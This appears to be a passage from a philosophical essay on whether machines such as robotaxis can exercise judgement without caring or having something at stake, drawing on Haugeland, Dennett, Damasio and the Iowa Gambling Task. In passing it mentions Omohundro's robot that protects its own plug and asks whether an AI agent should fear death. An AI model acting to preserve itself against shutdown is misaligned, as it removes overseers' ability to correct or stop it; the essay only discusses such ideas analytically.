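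A candle flame is also precarious, which suggests that precariousness alone doesn't mean much. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) recounts Bickhard's distinction between a flame, which sustains its own burning but can't change what it does to find better conditions, and a bacterium, which can. When the bacterium senses a chemical gradient, it can tumble and set off in another direction. It has more than one way to keep itself going and switches between them as its surroundings change.

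Felt concern is a stake that is experienced, as in fear or pain, and there is no agreed test for it. A racing heart and a report of fear are good evidence of fear in another person, whose body and brain resemble ours, but a program can produce the report without feeling anything. A machine could presumably also protect itself without being afraid. Spivak imagines an AI system that looks after the servers it runs on. He doesn't think that tracking their health, however well, would be enough for care. Something would have to make the system want the servers to be well, so that their decline bothered it and repairing them was the easiest way to stop being bothered. He says he doesn't know how to specify this. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Fisher asks whether an AI agent would or should fear death, and how such a fear should relate to sensible forms of self-preservation.

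### Six cases compared

These definitions give different answers for the same system.

| Case | Represented cost | Instrumental self-preservation | Homeostasis | Precariousness | Felt concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only a target temperature | No | No, it regulates the room | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, for losing | No, if it represents only the board | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | No, it has no designers | No, it doesn't plan | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
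| Present-day robotaxi | Yes | Probably none | Partly, for its battery | No | No evidence of any |
| Person driving | No, but the person foresees costs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person driving a car remotely | No, but the person foresees costs | Yes, but not by avoiding a crash | Yes, but a crash doesn't disturb it directly | Yes, but a crash doesn't endanger the driver | Yes, though not fear of injury |

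An ordinary chess program defends its king, but this isn't self-preservation, because checkmate doesn't harm the program. Omohundro's robot differs because its model of the world includes its own plug. A robotaxi's planner also avoids wrecking the car, but the collision penalty is enough to explain this, without any reasoning about what a wrecked car could no longer do.

The robotaxi's homeostasis is the most debatable entry. An electric car has a system that keeps its battery from overheating, which the battery does need, but the cooling has almost nothing to do with how the software chooses a path around a roadblock. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent should mean the state of its battery, the condition of its hardware or the skills it has learned. If it means skills, a car that detected a decline in its recognition of pedestrians and retrained itself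 would be a better candidate than one that cooled its battery.

A bacterium has homeostasis and precariousness, two kinds of stake that a robotaxi lacks or has only in part, but it couldn't drive. These stakes are therefore not sufficient for good judgement on the road, though they may be necessary.

Remote driving shows that we have to ask what a system stands to lose in a particular event. The Tesla staff who can take over a car remotely are mortal, but a crash won't injure them. *Desire homuncularism* cites Descartes's observation that we don't learn of damage to our bodies only intellectually, as a sailor learns of damage to a ship. Remote drivers are related to their cars in roughly the way the sailor is to the ship, although a sailor can drown if the ship sinks. Remote drivers may still dread hurting somebody or losing their job, so they can care about the outcome without the physical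 danger that usually accompanies that concern in driving.

### Other people's stakes

The harm that matters in a road accident falls mostly on people, and a system can represent their stake without having one itself. An actuary, for example, can estimate what a flood would cost thousands of strangers without standing to lose anything. Likewise, the 10,000-point collision penalty in the toy cost function mainly represents harm to passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. A bacterium, by contrast, has something to lose but presumably doesn't represent anyone else's losses.

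Making a car protect itself more can make it worse at protecting other people. Suppose a car chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty, and its designers set penalties of 300 points for scraping a barrier and 10,000 for hitting a cyclist. If staying in its lane carries a 5% chance of hitting a cyclist, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, so the car scrapes the barrier. If the designers add 400 points for damage to the car, the penalty for scraping rises to 700 and the car stays in its lane. The extra points make the car act as if it valued itself more, but they don't give it anything to lose.

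People care about other people's losses as well as calculating them. A lorry driver who brakes for a cat is in no danger from it, but a defender of the stake claim can say that the driver still has a stake, because running over the cat would be distressing. That reply is fair, but it moves the claim away from self-preservation. The claim would then be that the car lacks concern for others, which a driver can have without being in any danger.

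## The argument that judgement requires caring

Philosophers who doubt that computers can judge well usually mean that computers lack the kind of concern the lorry driver had for the cat. Only some of them trace that concern back to danger. The best-known version of this argument comes from the American philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in a 1979 essay on language that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

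That is a slogan, and it takes several steps to get from it to a conclusion about driving. The following argument combines ideas from a number of philosophers:

1. Sound judgement requires seeing what matters in a situation.
2. Things matter only to a being that cares.
3. A being can care only if it has something of its own at risk.
4. Present machines have nothing of their own at risk.
5. So present machines cannot judge soundly.

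Probably none of these philosophers would accept every line of the argument. Haugeland did more than anyone to support premise 2, but unlike the enactivists, he didn't think that caring depends on staying alive.

### Seeing what matters

At a rolling road block, the fact that matters is that the officer is keeping traffic away from something further on. A driver who misses this and notices only the make of the patrol car, the number of lanes or the state of the verge will probably judge badly. Premise 1 is therefore hard to dispute for unusual situations, even if people drive home on a quiet evening largely out of habit. The disagreement is about what a driver needs in order to recognise which facts matter.

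Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that judgement required a body and needs. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, quote his account of a disagreement with Minsky, who expected a few million facts about objects to solve the problem of commonsense knowledge. Dreyfus thought that storing the facts was easy and that the real problem was knowing which were relevant. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people's bodies and purposes shape what they notice in a situation from the start, so they don't begin with neutral facts and then sort them. For example, a cyclist notices a wet tram rail that a motorist on the same street overlooks.

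Haugeland shared this worry. In a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he illustrated it with a sentence the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used in 1960: "The box was in the pen." A translator knows that "pen" must mean a playpen, because an ordinary box won't fit inside a fountain pen. A program could store the sizes of these objects and still have no way to find out that size settles the question. If the previous sentence is "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen. Haugeland said that AI struggled with this problem for a generation and that the results were never better than dismal.

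Language models now handle sentences like these well, which is a problem for Dreyfus's argument. Durt and colleagues concede that GPT-3 often wrote as if it had common sense, and that such models seem to pick out the relevant facts in many situations. They explain this without crediting the models with understanding. Human language use is full of patterns, they argue, and a statistical model of those patterns captures part of the meaning. On this account, a model can learn what is relevant from the writing of people who care. It can learn from cyclists that a wet tram rail matters, for example, even though it has never fallen off a bicycle.

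A defender of the argument can reply that borrowed relevance doesn't cover every situation. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute to the late philosopher, Mitchell (2026) retells a Sesame Street story in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After touring several rooms, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Mitchell thinks AI still can't deal reliably with the world outside that door, however much training it has had.

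Smith's explanation was that the world doesn't come divided into objects, and that people divide it up in ways that suit their projects. Mitchell adds that language models receive these divisions ready-made in human text. A robotaxi's label "police car" exists because people found police cars worth telling apart from taxis. If something appears on the road that nobody has yet found worth naming, a car that relies on other people's concerns may have none to guide it.

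The defender may be right that a machine without concerns of its own would fail here, but that is a prediction about performance, and philosophy can't confirm it. Human drivers also learn most of what they know about relevance from other people, and a driver who met the unnamed thing would presumably combine old knowledge in a new way. The defender needs a reason to think that only a being with its own concerns can do that.

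### Whether things matter only to those who care

Premise 2 sounds almost true by definition, but it is less closely connected to premise 1 than it seems. An actuary can work out what a flood would cost strangers without caring about them. The defender therefore has to add that nobody could see what matters to others unless some things mattered to them too. The actuary is no counterexample to this stronger claim, since actuaries care about plenty of other things.

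In his essay, Haugeland supports the stronger claim by asking what a reader must have to understand a text. He describes four kinds of "holism", cases in which we can grasp a part only through some larger whole. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, revisits them with language models in mind.

The simplest kind of holism appears in chess, where a move makes sense only given the rules and the moves before it. Common-sense holism is the need for background knowledge at any point in a conversation. In the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader has to know something about raincoats to tell that "it" means the raincoat. Situation holism is the need to keep track of a whole state of affairs. The notes for Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* illustrate it with a story whose joke depends on several sentences together. Khoja sees the moon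 in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock and then breaks loose. Khoja falls backwards, sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having returned it there.

Lemelin thinks language models now appear to meet all three conditions. ChatGPT explained to him why it must be the raincoat that is wet. Researchers also concede that such models have beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of similarly ambiguous sentences.

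Haugeland's fourth kind of holism, existential holism, concerns the reader rather than the text. He thought that only a being that cares about who it is can care about guilt, folly, self-respect, achievement, life or death. Since ordinary conversation is full of these things, he concluded that only such a being can really read. A similar thought applies to some decisions on the road. Suppose a driver passes a parked car at night and glimpses someone slumped over the wheel. The road ahead is clear and no traffic rule applies, but the driver may wonder what sort of person would drive on, and turn back.

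Lemelin rejects what he calls "additive" views, which treat caring as one more module that an engineer could add to a robotaxi's perception, prediction and planning. He draws on the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argues that reason changes what human perception is, rather than adding a layer to the kind of perception that animals have. In Lemelin's view, caring changes understanding in the same way. He denies that people and machines have equivalent abilities, even if their results look alike, so he rejects the common argument that both may understand by different means, just as birds and aeroplanes both fly.

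Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies a similar idea to judgement. Smith distinguishes judgement from "reckoning", the calculation at which AI systems already excel. He defines judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it must suit the situation. Mitchell reports that Smith thought a system must both distinguish right from wrong, or appearance from reality, and care about the difference. He said that most computer systems represent the world in ways that matter to us but not to them.

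The toy planner is a clear case of reckoning. It ranks passing on the shoulder above waiting, and nothing in its calculation distinguishes "the road is clear" from "my model represents the road as clear". A human driver who senses that something is odd can doubt their own impression of the road, because they care about the road itself. But engineers can give software a measure of its own uncertainty and a penalty for ignoring it. Smith would call this more reckoning, and he may be right, but he then has to explain what the car would still do wrong.

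Daniel Dennett raised a different objection, that a goal may be real no matter where it came from. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagines someone who wants to live to see the 25th century and arranges to hibernate in a capsule until then. A fixed shelter might lose its power supply, so the sleeper has a robot built to carry the capsule. For centuries the robot must find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots on similar missions, all without help. The designers can't foresee what it will meet, so they have to let it set its own subordinate goals. All of these goals derive from the sleeper's wish to survive.

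Dennett points out that people are in much the same position as the robot if biologists are right to describe organisms as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection gave us hunger, fear and love of our children because these helped to pass on genes. If being designed for something else's benefit meant that the robot's goals were not its own, our goals would not be our own either.

In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) add an account of how training could produce aims. A heart has the aim of circulating blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so, and an orange juicer has the aim of extracting juice because its designers intended it to. A language model fits neither pattern well, because nobody designed its final settings and it has no ancestors. But training strengthens some settings and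 weakens others according to a standard of success, and Cappelen and Dever think it would be unacceptably human-centred to accept that feedback from evolution can create aims but deny that feedback from training can. By this reasoning, the simulated car that learned to drive through plastic bags and brake for concrete blocks has the aim of avoiding solid obstacles.

A defender can accept all this and still keep premise 2, because something can have an aim without caring about it, as a heart does with circulating blood. In the 1950s the philosopher Hans Jonas made this point about machines by distinguishing serving a purpose from having one. A homing torpedo corrects its course towards a ship, but the purpose is the navy's. Dennett would deny that this line is sharp. In his view, caring is built from many simpler aims like the heart's, so more of them in the right arrangement could amount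 to caring.

Haugeland instead said that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, while a computer has to run whatever program has the highest priority (Haugeland and Pagondiotis). In *Language, Technology, & Care*, Rousse (2025) makes a related point about the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI system that turns everything it can into paperclips. Rousse says the system has a goal but can't consider why paperclips should matter to anybody.

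A robotaxi can break one rule to obey a higher-priority one, as when it crosses a solid line to avoid a cyclist. Haugeland considered the idea that a person who breaks a rule for reasons of conscience is just obeying a higher-priority rule, and called it "absurd, and even vile". He said that distinguishing what one ought to do from what one is told to do means deciding who one is. Many people will sympathise, but this restates the difference between conscience and rule-following without showing that no arrangement of aims could produce conscience.

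### Whether caring needs something at risk

Jonas gave premise 3 its best defence in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone goes on existing without doing anything, but a living thing's existence always depends on what it does next. Jonas thought that concern began with life, because living things were the first to which it mattered how things turned out.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, an enactivist cognitive scientist, saw a gap in this argument. Staying alive is all or nothing, so by itself it can't explain why one situation is a little worse than another. In a 2005 paper he argued that things can go better or worse from an organism's own point of view only if, besides staying alive, it can register that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and act before it reaches them.

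If Jonas and Di Paolo are right, the robotaxi lacks the source of all caring. But their account also implies that a bacterium is a more promising judge than a chess computer, and it leaves much unexplained about how to get from finding sugar to handling a rolling road block. They could answer that they describe only the foundation, and that human judgement requires much more.

Lemelin explains that when Haugeland, following Heidegger, writes about death, he means the collapse of a way of life and of the sense of self that went with it, not the death of the body. His version of risk therefore has little to do with staying alive. Haugeland's best example is a scientist who gives up the theory behind a whole career because it no longer fits the observations. Nobody need be in physical danger, but the scientist may have to ask who he or she is professionally once the speciality has collapsed.

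The same interview describes two levels of this responsibility. At the first, an ordinary scientist gives a damn when theory and observation conflict, and works to reconcile them. At the second, that work has failed for so long that the scientist has to face giving up the whole framework. Haugeland thought that no one's thoughts could be about the world in the full sense unless some people were, at least sometimes, capable of the second level.

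A bacterium has nothing at risk by Haugeland's standard, but a Tesla employee who drives a car from a distant office might have a lot. If she thinks of herself as a careful driver and hits a cyclist, she may no longer be able to see herself that way. An immortal being could also lose its understanding of itself, even though it can't die.

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, moves further from biology by arguing that care is a group of related skills rather than a feeling. These skills include being struck by what matters instead of staying locked in problem-solving, putting it into words, taking a stand on it despite uncertainty, and coordinating with other people so that commitments become real. In his 2025 talk, he had listed mortality among the dimensions of caring, on the grounds that how things matter to us depends on the fact that we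 will die.

Driving may call on some of these skills. Drivers who stop when a passer-by waves them down are struck by something outside their route plan, and they take a stand by trusting the wave without being certain of it. If caring is largely a matter of skill, it may come in degrees, and it isn't obvious why a machine couldn't acquire part of it. Rousse doesn't draw that conclusion. He worries mainly that people's own skills may waste away if AI systems pre-select their options and solve every problem immediately.

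The main objection to premise 3 is that people can care about others with nothing of their own at risk. A woman who knows she will die tonight may spend her last hours making sure that a neighbour's child gets the money for a school trip, though she won't live to be pleased or disappointed by the outcome. Personal risk can also impair judgement, which by Smith's own definition requires dispassionate thought. Courts remove judges who stand to gain or lose from the verdict, and a driver afraid of the lorry behind may pay too little attention to the pedestrian in front.

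Defenders could reply that the dying woman still has something at risk, because she will have failed at something she cares about if the money doesn't arrive. This keeps the link between caring and risk, but makes the risk a result of caring rather than a precondition for it. A machine that cared about pedestrians would then have something at risk too. We couldn't use the absence of risk to show that a machine doesn't care, because we would first have to know whether it cares.

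The other reply is about development. Babies want food and warmth long before they worry about a neighbour's child, and Jonas would say that without needs of their own they could never have started to care about others. Caring may have grown out of having something to lose in people, but that leaves open whether it must do so in every kind of mind. Flight began with animals that flapped their wings, but engineers found that wings could stay fixed. Lemelin would object to the comparison, since he thinks that functional likeness doesn't amount to having the same ability. But that objection relies on his account of what understanding is, rather than on how babies develop.

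### What present machines have at risk

If "at risk" means what Jonas meant, premise 4 is true of robotaxis, because they aren't precarious. The premise is harder to check in Haugeland's sense, because it then depends on whether the software has any commitments whose collapse would be a loss to it. In 1979 Haugeland wrote that machines, "at present", have no personality and so nothing can matter to them. By 2006 he was "quite confident" that computational machines can't take responsibility.

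Mitchell holds that chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires without having any, because they have no self for which anything is at stake, though she says this is her own view. She also quotes Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of cognitive science, who said that robots won't take over "because they couldn't care less". These judgements are mostly about what such systems obviously lack, and few people would dispute them for a car, but they don't show what engineers could build. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) uses Haugeland and Heidegger to argue that, given enough time, we might make computers give a damn by improving their ability to take account of limits, time and a complex world. So even people who share Haugeland's starting point don't all agree that his conclusion is permanent.

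Winograd thinks we should instead work out what it would mean to build and use systems that support human concern and care. Rousse quotes this from "Machines of Caring Grace", Winograd's 2024 reply to an essay in Boston Review (2024). A robotaxi needn't care about anyone to support human care. The people who choose its penalties and answer its requests for help would do the caring and remain answerable for the results. In his talk *What's up with AI*, Winograd (2025) lists "abandoning responsibility" among the problems that AI already causes. For him, a car's lack of concern would be a reason for people to keep that responsibility, not a reason to make the car care.

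### Turning the argument round

Cappelen and Dever object to arguments of this kind, which they call the Game of Lacks. A sceptic says that a system lacks some ingredient, such as a body, a concept of truth, the capacity for pleasure or, in our case, caring. The sceptic then claims that a mental ability requires this ingredient and concludes that the system lacks the ability. Cappelen and Dever suggest three responses. We can deny that the ability requires the ingredient, show that the system has the ingredient, or start from the evidence that the system has the ability and conclude that one of the sceptic's premises is false.

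The sceptic argues that judging requires caring, that a driverless car doesn't care, and that it therefore doesn't judge. Someone who has watched the car deal sensibly with thousands of junctions could agree that judging requires caring, but argue that since the car judges, it must care. Both arguments are valid, so which one to accept depends on whether we are surer that the car doesn't care or that it judges.

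Most people will find it absurd that a robotaxi cares. They can reject that conclusion, but they then have reason to doubt either that the car judges or that judging requires caring. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the car cares and a 60% chance that it judges. They must then think there is at least a 55% chance that it judges without caring, so they can give the claim that judging requires caring a probability of at most 45%. Anyone who finds it plausible that the car judges but doesn't care has a reason to doubt that claim.

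Defenders can reply that nobody has ever observed a car judging. We observe sensible conduct, and the dispute is about whether judgement lies behind it. Cappelen and Dever think we should trust ordinary observations, such as that a chatbot answered a question, until someone gives us a serious reason not to. This is more persuasive for a chatbot than for a car whose designers can show us the cost function. Even so, "it only minimises a cost" isn't a good enough reason by itself. Cappelen and Dever compare such arguments to inferring that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player from the fact that he is one.

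They also warn against treating poor performance as evidence of having no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and burst into tears on the advice of imaginary friends, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. The Waymo that tried to overtake a rolling road block may likewise have judged badly rather than not judged at all. This distinction makes no difference to safety, but it matters to anyone who cites strange failures as proof that something essential is missing.

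The ingredient that machines are said to lack also changes over time. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* notes an irony in denying minds to machines because they lack the emotion and perception we share with other animals. Philosophers once denied minds to animals because they couldn't do mathematics, which computers can do. This shift suggests that we should ask for a reason each time somebody picks a new ingredient. Emotion may still matter, since the older philosophers may have picked the wrong one.

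### Two cars that drive identically

Imagine two robotaxis that always drive in exactly the same way, and would have done so in any other situation either might have met. They brake at the same moment for the same ball and hang back at the same road blocks. A crash would wreck either car, but only one of them would itself be harmed, in whatever sense the defender of the argument thinks important. The wreck of the other would only be damage to somebody's property. Does only the car that can be harmed exercise judgement?

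In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room, following written instructions for handling Chinese symbols. His answers to questions in Chinese become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, although he doesn't know a word of the language. Someone could argue by analogy that if perfect answers don't require understanding, perfect driving presumably doesn't require judgement.

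Haugeland couldn't argue this way, because he thought Searle's argument missed the point. Searle plays the processor that follows the rules, but the claim was that the whole system would understand Chinese, including its rules and its store of knowledge, not that the processor would. Similarly, we shouldn't expect a cost function to judge, but it doesn't follow that the whole car can't. Haugeland would have to say that the invulnerable car fails to judge because it can't take responsibility for what it does, however well it drives.

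Sloman argued in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985) that disputes over whether machines really understand are disputes about definitions, with an ethical question left over, so he would probably have been impatient with the question here. His argument fits the two cars well, because we already know how both behave and which can come to harm, and there may be no further fact about whether they judge. The ethical question is real. We might owe the vulnerable car something, and sending it into a burning tunnel could be wrong in a way that sending the other car wouldn't be.

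I don't think definitions are quite so unimportant. We praise people for good judgement and blame them for bad, and this may make sense only if they can answer for what they did. If so, and if being open to harm brings responsibility with it, the vulnerable car might be eligible for praise and the other car wouldn't be. But a road worker beyond the road block has no reason to prefer one car to the other.

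The thought experiment therefore separates two claims that the conclusion "present machines cannot judge soundly" combines. The first is that a machine that doesn't care will sooner or later act badly in situations that a caring driver would handle well. The second is that whatever such a machine does, it isn't judging. Lemelin argues almost entirely for the second claim, since he sees no sign of a principled limit on what language models can produce. He could accept that robotaxis will one day drive better than anyone and still deny that they understand road signs.

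Some defenders of the argument will deny that two cars could always drive identically if only one had something to lose. They can say that the car with nothing to lose would eventually drive differently, because its designers could never list everything the vulnerable car would notice for itself. This reply is sensible, but it no longer rests on an analysis of the word "judgement". It is a prediction about how machines will behave, and a long record of good driving in new situations would count against it.

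Smith seems to have needed both claims. He was terrified that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that call for genuine judgement, which is dangerous only if those systems do worse there. But his reasons mostly concern what it takes to be committed to the world, and a machine could lack that commitment and still stop for a child following a ball into the road. To support the claim about conduct, he would have needed to compare drivers who know the same things but differ in how much they care. No one has built such a pair of cars. The closest comparison comes from people who lost some of their capacity for feeling through brain injury but kept their intelligence.

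## Feeling and danger in human judgement

In *Descartes' Error*, his 1994 book on emotion and reason, the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient who had lost part of his frontal lobes to disease. The man could still speak, calculate and remember well, but he hardly seemed to feel anything, and he made one blunder after another in daily life. The case gave Damasio reason to doubt what he had grown up believing, that sound decisions come from a cool head.

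Patients like him can test only part of the philosophers' argument, because they haven't lost every kind of stake. Their injuries weakened their felt concern, but they can still go broke, get hurt and die like anyone else. If they judge badly, this may show that judgement needs feeling, but it can't show that judgement needs a body in danger. To test that, we have to look at healthy people who are temporarily out of danger, such as drivers in simulators.

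### How a feeling might steer a choice

The damage in these patients centres on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Damasio (1996) explains their trouble in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*. His hypothesis is that bodily feelings attached to options, called somatic markers, steer choice before or during deliberation ("somatic" means "of the body").

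Suppose a driver once overtook a tractor just before a bend and narrowly missed an oncoming van. His heart jumped and his stomach tightened. According to the hypothesis, the ventromedial cortex recorded a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. The link can bring the state back but doesn't store it. Years later, he comes up behind another tractor. He thinks of possible actions and their likely outcomes, and the thought of overtaking triggers the link.

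The bodily state can now return in two ways. In what Damasio calls the "body loop", the heart and gut change, and nerves carry signals of the change to the brain. In the "as if body loop", the brain areas that map the body adopt the same pattern without any change in the body. Either way, something unpleasant accompanies the thought of overtaking, so the driver drops the idea or treats it with suspicion. He may notice this as a gut feeling or not notice it at all.

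The shortcut could matter a good deal in a car. Damasio estimated, in an interview with Johnson (*Thinking Faster*, 2004), that the route through the body might take more than a second and the shortcut about a tenth of a second. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 27 metres in a second.

Damasio thinks that feelings narrow the options until there are few enough to reason about, and help to keep attention on those that remain. Reasoning still makes the decision. Without these feelings, he argues, all the options look about equally good, and the person has to work through them by logic alone, which is slow and may leave out what experience has taught.

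In an early test, Damasio and his colleague Daniel Tranel measured skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly. Patients with frontal damage responded normally to a sudden noise, so their bodies could still react. The researchers then showed them hundreds of slides, most of them bland and a few disturbing. Healthy people reacted to the disturbing ones, and so did people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The frontal patients' recordings were flat, even though they could discuss the same pictures afterwards, so their knowledge of what they had seen no longer triggered a bodily response.

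### Four decks of cards

The patients' trouble was obvious in daily life but barely showed up in laboratory tests. A patient known as E.V.R. got perfect scores on a standard card-sorting test and solved ethical dilemmas on paper as well as anyone. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a game designed to detect what was wrong with him, which psychologists now call the Iowa Gambling Task.

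The player starts with $2,000 in play money and takes cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player's aim is to make as much money as possible, and nobody tells the player that the game will end after 100 cards. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the payments card by card, and the first ten cards of each deck work out like this:

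| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

At these rates, 100 cards from decks A and B would cost $2,500, which is more than the whole loan, and 100 cards from C and D would earn $2,500. Players can't work this out as they play. Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy people with superior memory and IQ to keep track of the penalties aloud, and even they couldn't give the net gain or loss for each deck.

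The 44 healthy players, aged 20 to 79, tried all the decks, favoured the high-paying A and B for a while and then moved to C and D. E.V.R. and six others with similar injuries began in the same way but kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played like the healthy group, although several had poor memories. The healthy players improved with practice, but E.V.R. did not improve over four tests spread across more than six months.

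After a heavy penalty, the patients avoided the deck for a few turns, as healthy players did, but they came back sooner. When the researchers put the penalties up front and the rewards later, the immediate penalties deterred the patients. So neither greed nor indifference to punishment explained their play. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were unresponsive to the future, whether it was good or bad.

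That left two possible explanations. Either the patients could imagine future losses but couldn't hold them in mind long enough to use them, or they could do both but nothing marked the losses as bad. Only the second is a somatic marker explanation, and the researchers looked for evidence of it by recording skin responses during the game. Damasio reports that healthy players began to respond in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and that these responses grew as the game went on. The patients had no such response beforehand, though they did respond when they lost money.

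So the patients still had something to lose and apparently still minded losing it, but the coming loss didn't influence their choices. This complicates comparing them with robotaxis, because the car has the opposite defect. The toy planner counts the probability of a future crash, so a future loss affects every choice it makes, but it feels nothing before or after the loss.

### What the players knew

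In 1997 the Iowa group went further and claimed that healthy players make good choices before they know which decks are good. The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked the players to say all they knew and felt about it. Early on, players had little to report, yet their skin was already responding and their choices seemed to be improving.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions were too vague, since people may not mention an idea they are still unsure of. They gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire at the same intervals, asking them to rate each deck, estimate its average gain or loss, and name the one they would choose if they had to stay with it. Another 20 students got the original questions, and their results matched the Iowa group's.

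When asked the detailed questions, most players could identify a better deck from the first interruption onwards. "Better" here means better on the cards the player had seen so far, because the expensive decks come out ahead at first. Players named the better decks more reliably than they chose them, and almost everyone who chose well could also give estimates that would have justified the choice. If players know this much this early, we need not suppose that an unconscious bodily signal is guiding them.

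Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the objection missed the theory's main point, which is that emotional signals help people act on what they know, whether or not that knowledge is conscious. Their best evidence was that several patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. They added that even Maia and McClelland's healthy students did not play as well as their knowledge allowed.

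Maia and McClelland (2005) had a simpler explanation for the students. Someone who is still unsure about a deck has a good reason to try it again now and then. They explained the patients' choices by the order of the cards. The first eight cards from deck B pay $800 without a penalty, and the $1,250 loss comes only on the ninth. Everybody therefore first learns that a bad deck is good and then has to unlearn it, which people with this injury find difficult even in much simpler games. When the neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove the early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. Rearranging the cards shouldn't have removed the patients' problem if the cause was missing markers.

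The Iowa group answered that unlearning also depends on an emotional signal for the player to stop. Maia and McClelland replied that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain that helps to select actions, so a stop signal needn't involve the body. By this stage, both sides agree that the region helps people to abandon a choice that has turned bad, but they disagree about whether it does so through feeling.

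Later work has mostly weakened the case for the hypothesis. Maia and McClelland hadn't recorded skin responses, so they couldn't rule out that the body had reacted before their students knew anything. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013) examined both knowledge and bodily responses, and found that learning followed what players knew rather than a difference in their bodily responses. Healthy players are also a less impressive standard than they first seemed, since *Immediate gain is long-term loss* cites a growing number of studies in which they prefer deck B, which has nine good cards and one very bad one.

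How much this matters depends on how much the hypothesis rests on the game. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, in their critical review *The somatic marker hypothesis* (2006), say that the evidence comes largely from the game, while Bechara and colleagues insist that the patients came first and are still the main evidence. Either way, people with normal intelligence and plenty of knowledge did lose money, friends and social standing after an injury to one part of the brain. Something other than knowledge and logic must have been helping them before. It may have been feeling, but that part of the brain does several jobs, and an injury doesn't remove just one of them.

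Even if Damasio is right, his theory only partly supports the view that a driver must feel something to judge well, because he allows markers to work unconsciously. In one of his examples, a worker bumblebee learns after as few as three visits which colour of flower is likely to hold nectar. A chemical signal responds to the nectar and makes the bee more inclined to land on that colour next time. Damasio calls this a choice, though neither conscious nor deliberate. The bee's learning closely resembles reinforcement learning, in which a simulated car's reward only raised or lowered a number.

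### The icy road and the appointment book

*Descartes' Error* also contains two stories that people often retell without the theory. Both are about the same patient, on consecutive days.

Damasio's patient had driven himself to the laboratory in winter, after freezing rain. When Damasio asked about the journey, the man said it had been fine, though ice called for some attention to the proper procedures. He had seen cars and trucks slide off the road because their drivers ignored these procedures. A woman just ahead of him had skidded on a patch of ice, panicked, braked and ended up in a ditch. He then drove calmly over the same patch. Damasio thinks the man's lack of somatic markers was an enormous advantage here, because most people would have had to fight the urge to brake.

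The next day Damasio offered him two dates, a few days apart, for his next visit. The man took out his appointment book and spent almost half an hour going through the reasons for and against each, including his other engagements and the possible weather. Eventually the researchers told him to come on the second date. He said "That's fine," put the book away and left.

The first story suggests that fear can ruin a decision when the right action is a known procedure that goes against instinct. The man on the ice had to carry out the procedure without fear interfering, but he didn't have to work out what mattered. A driverless car ought to do that sort of task well.

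The appointment is closer to what we have been calling judgement. The man failed to see that either date would have done. Damasio says that anyone else would have felt how ridiculous the exercise was, imagined what the onlookers thought and more or less tossed a coin. But this is an odd case to cite for the claim that judgement requires something to lose, because so little depended on the choice. Engineers can also prevent endless deliberation simply by setting a time limit. A car's planner has to produce a path several times a second whether or not it has finished comparing the alternatives. A cleverer program could stop once further thought was no longer worth the delay. If the better date would save the man at most five minutes, he shouldn't spend thirty finding it. Estimating how much is at stake in an unfamiliar situation may itself require judgement, but it's not clear that a program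 would have to feel embarrassment to do it.

Neither story is strong evidence. Several researchers watched the scene with the appointment book, but the drive over the ice is the patient's own account. Nobody counted the healthy drivers who crossed the same patch safely, or knows how this man drove on ice before his injury. Difficulty finishing any task would explain the half-hour just as well as a lack of feeling would. Damasio also chose both stories to illustrate a theory he already held. Johnson's retelling even changes the details, with the man driving home on a stormy night.

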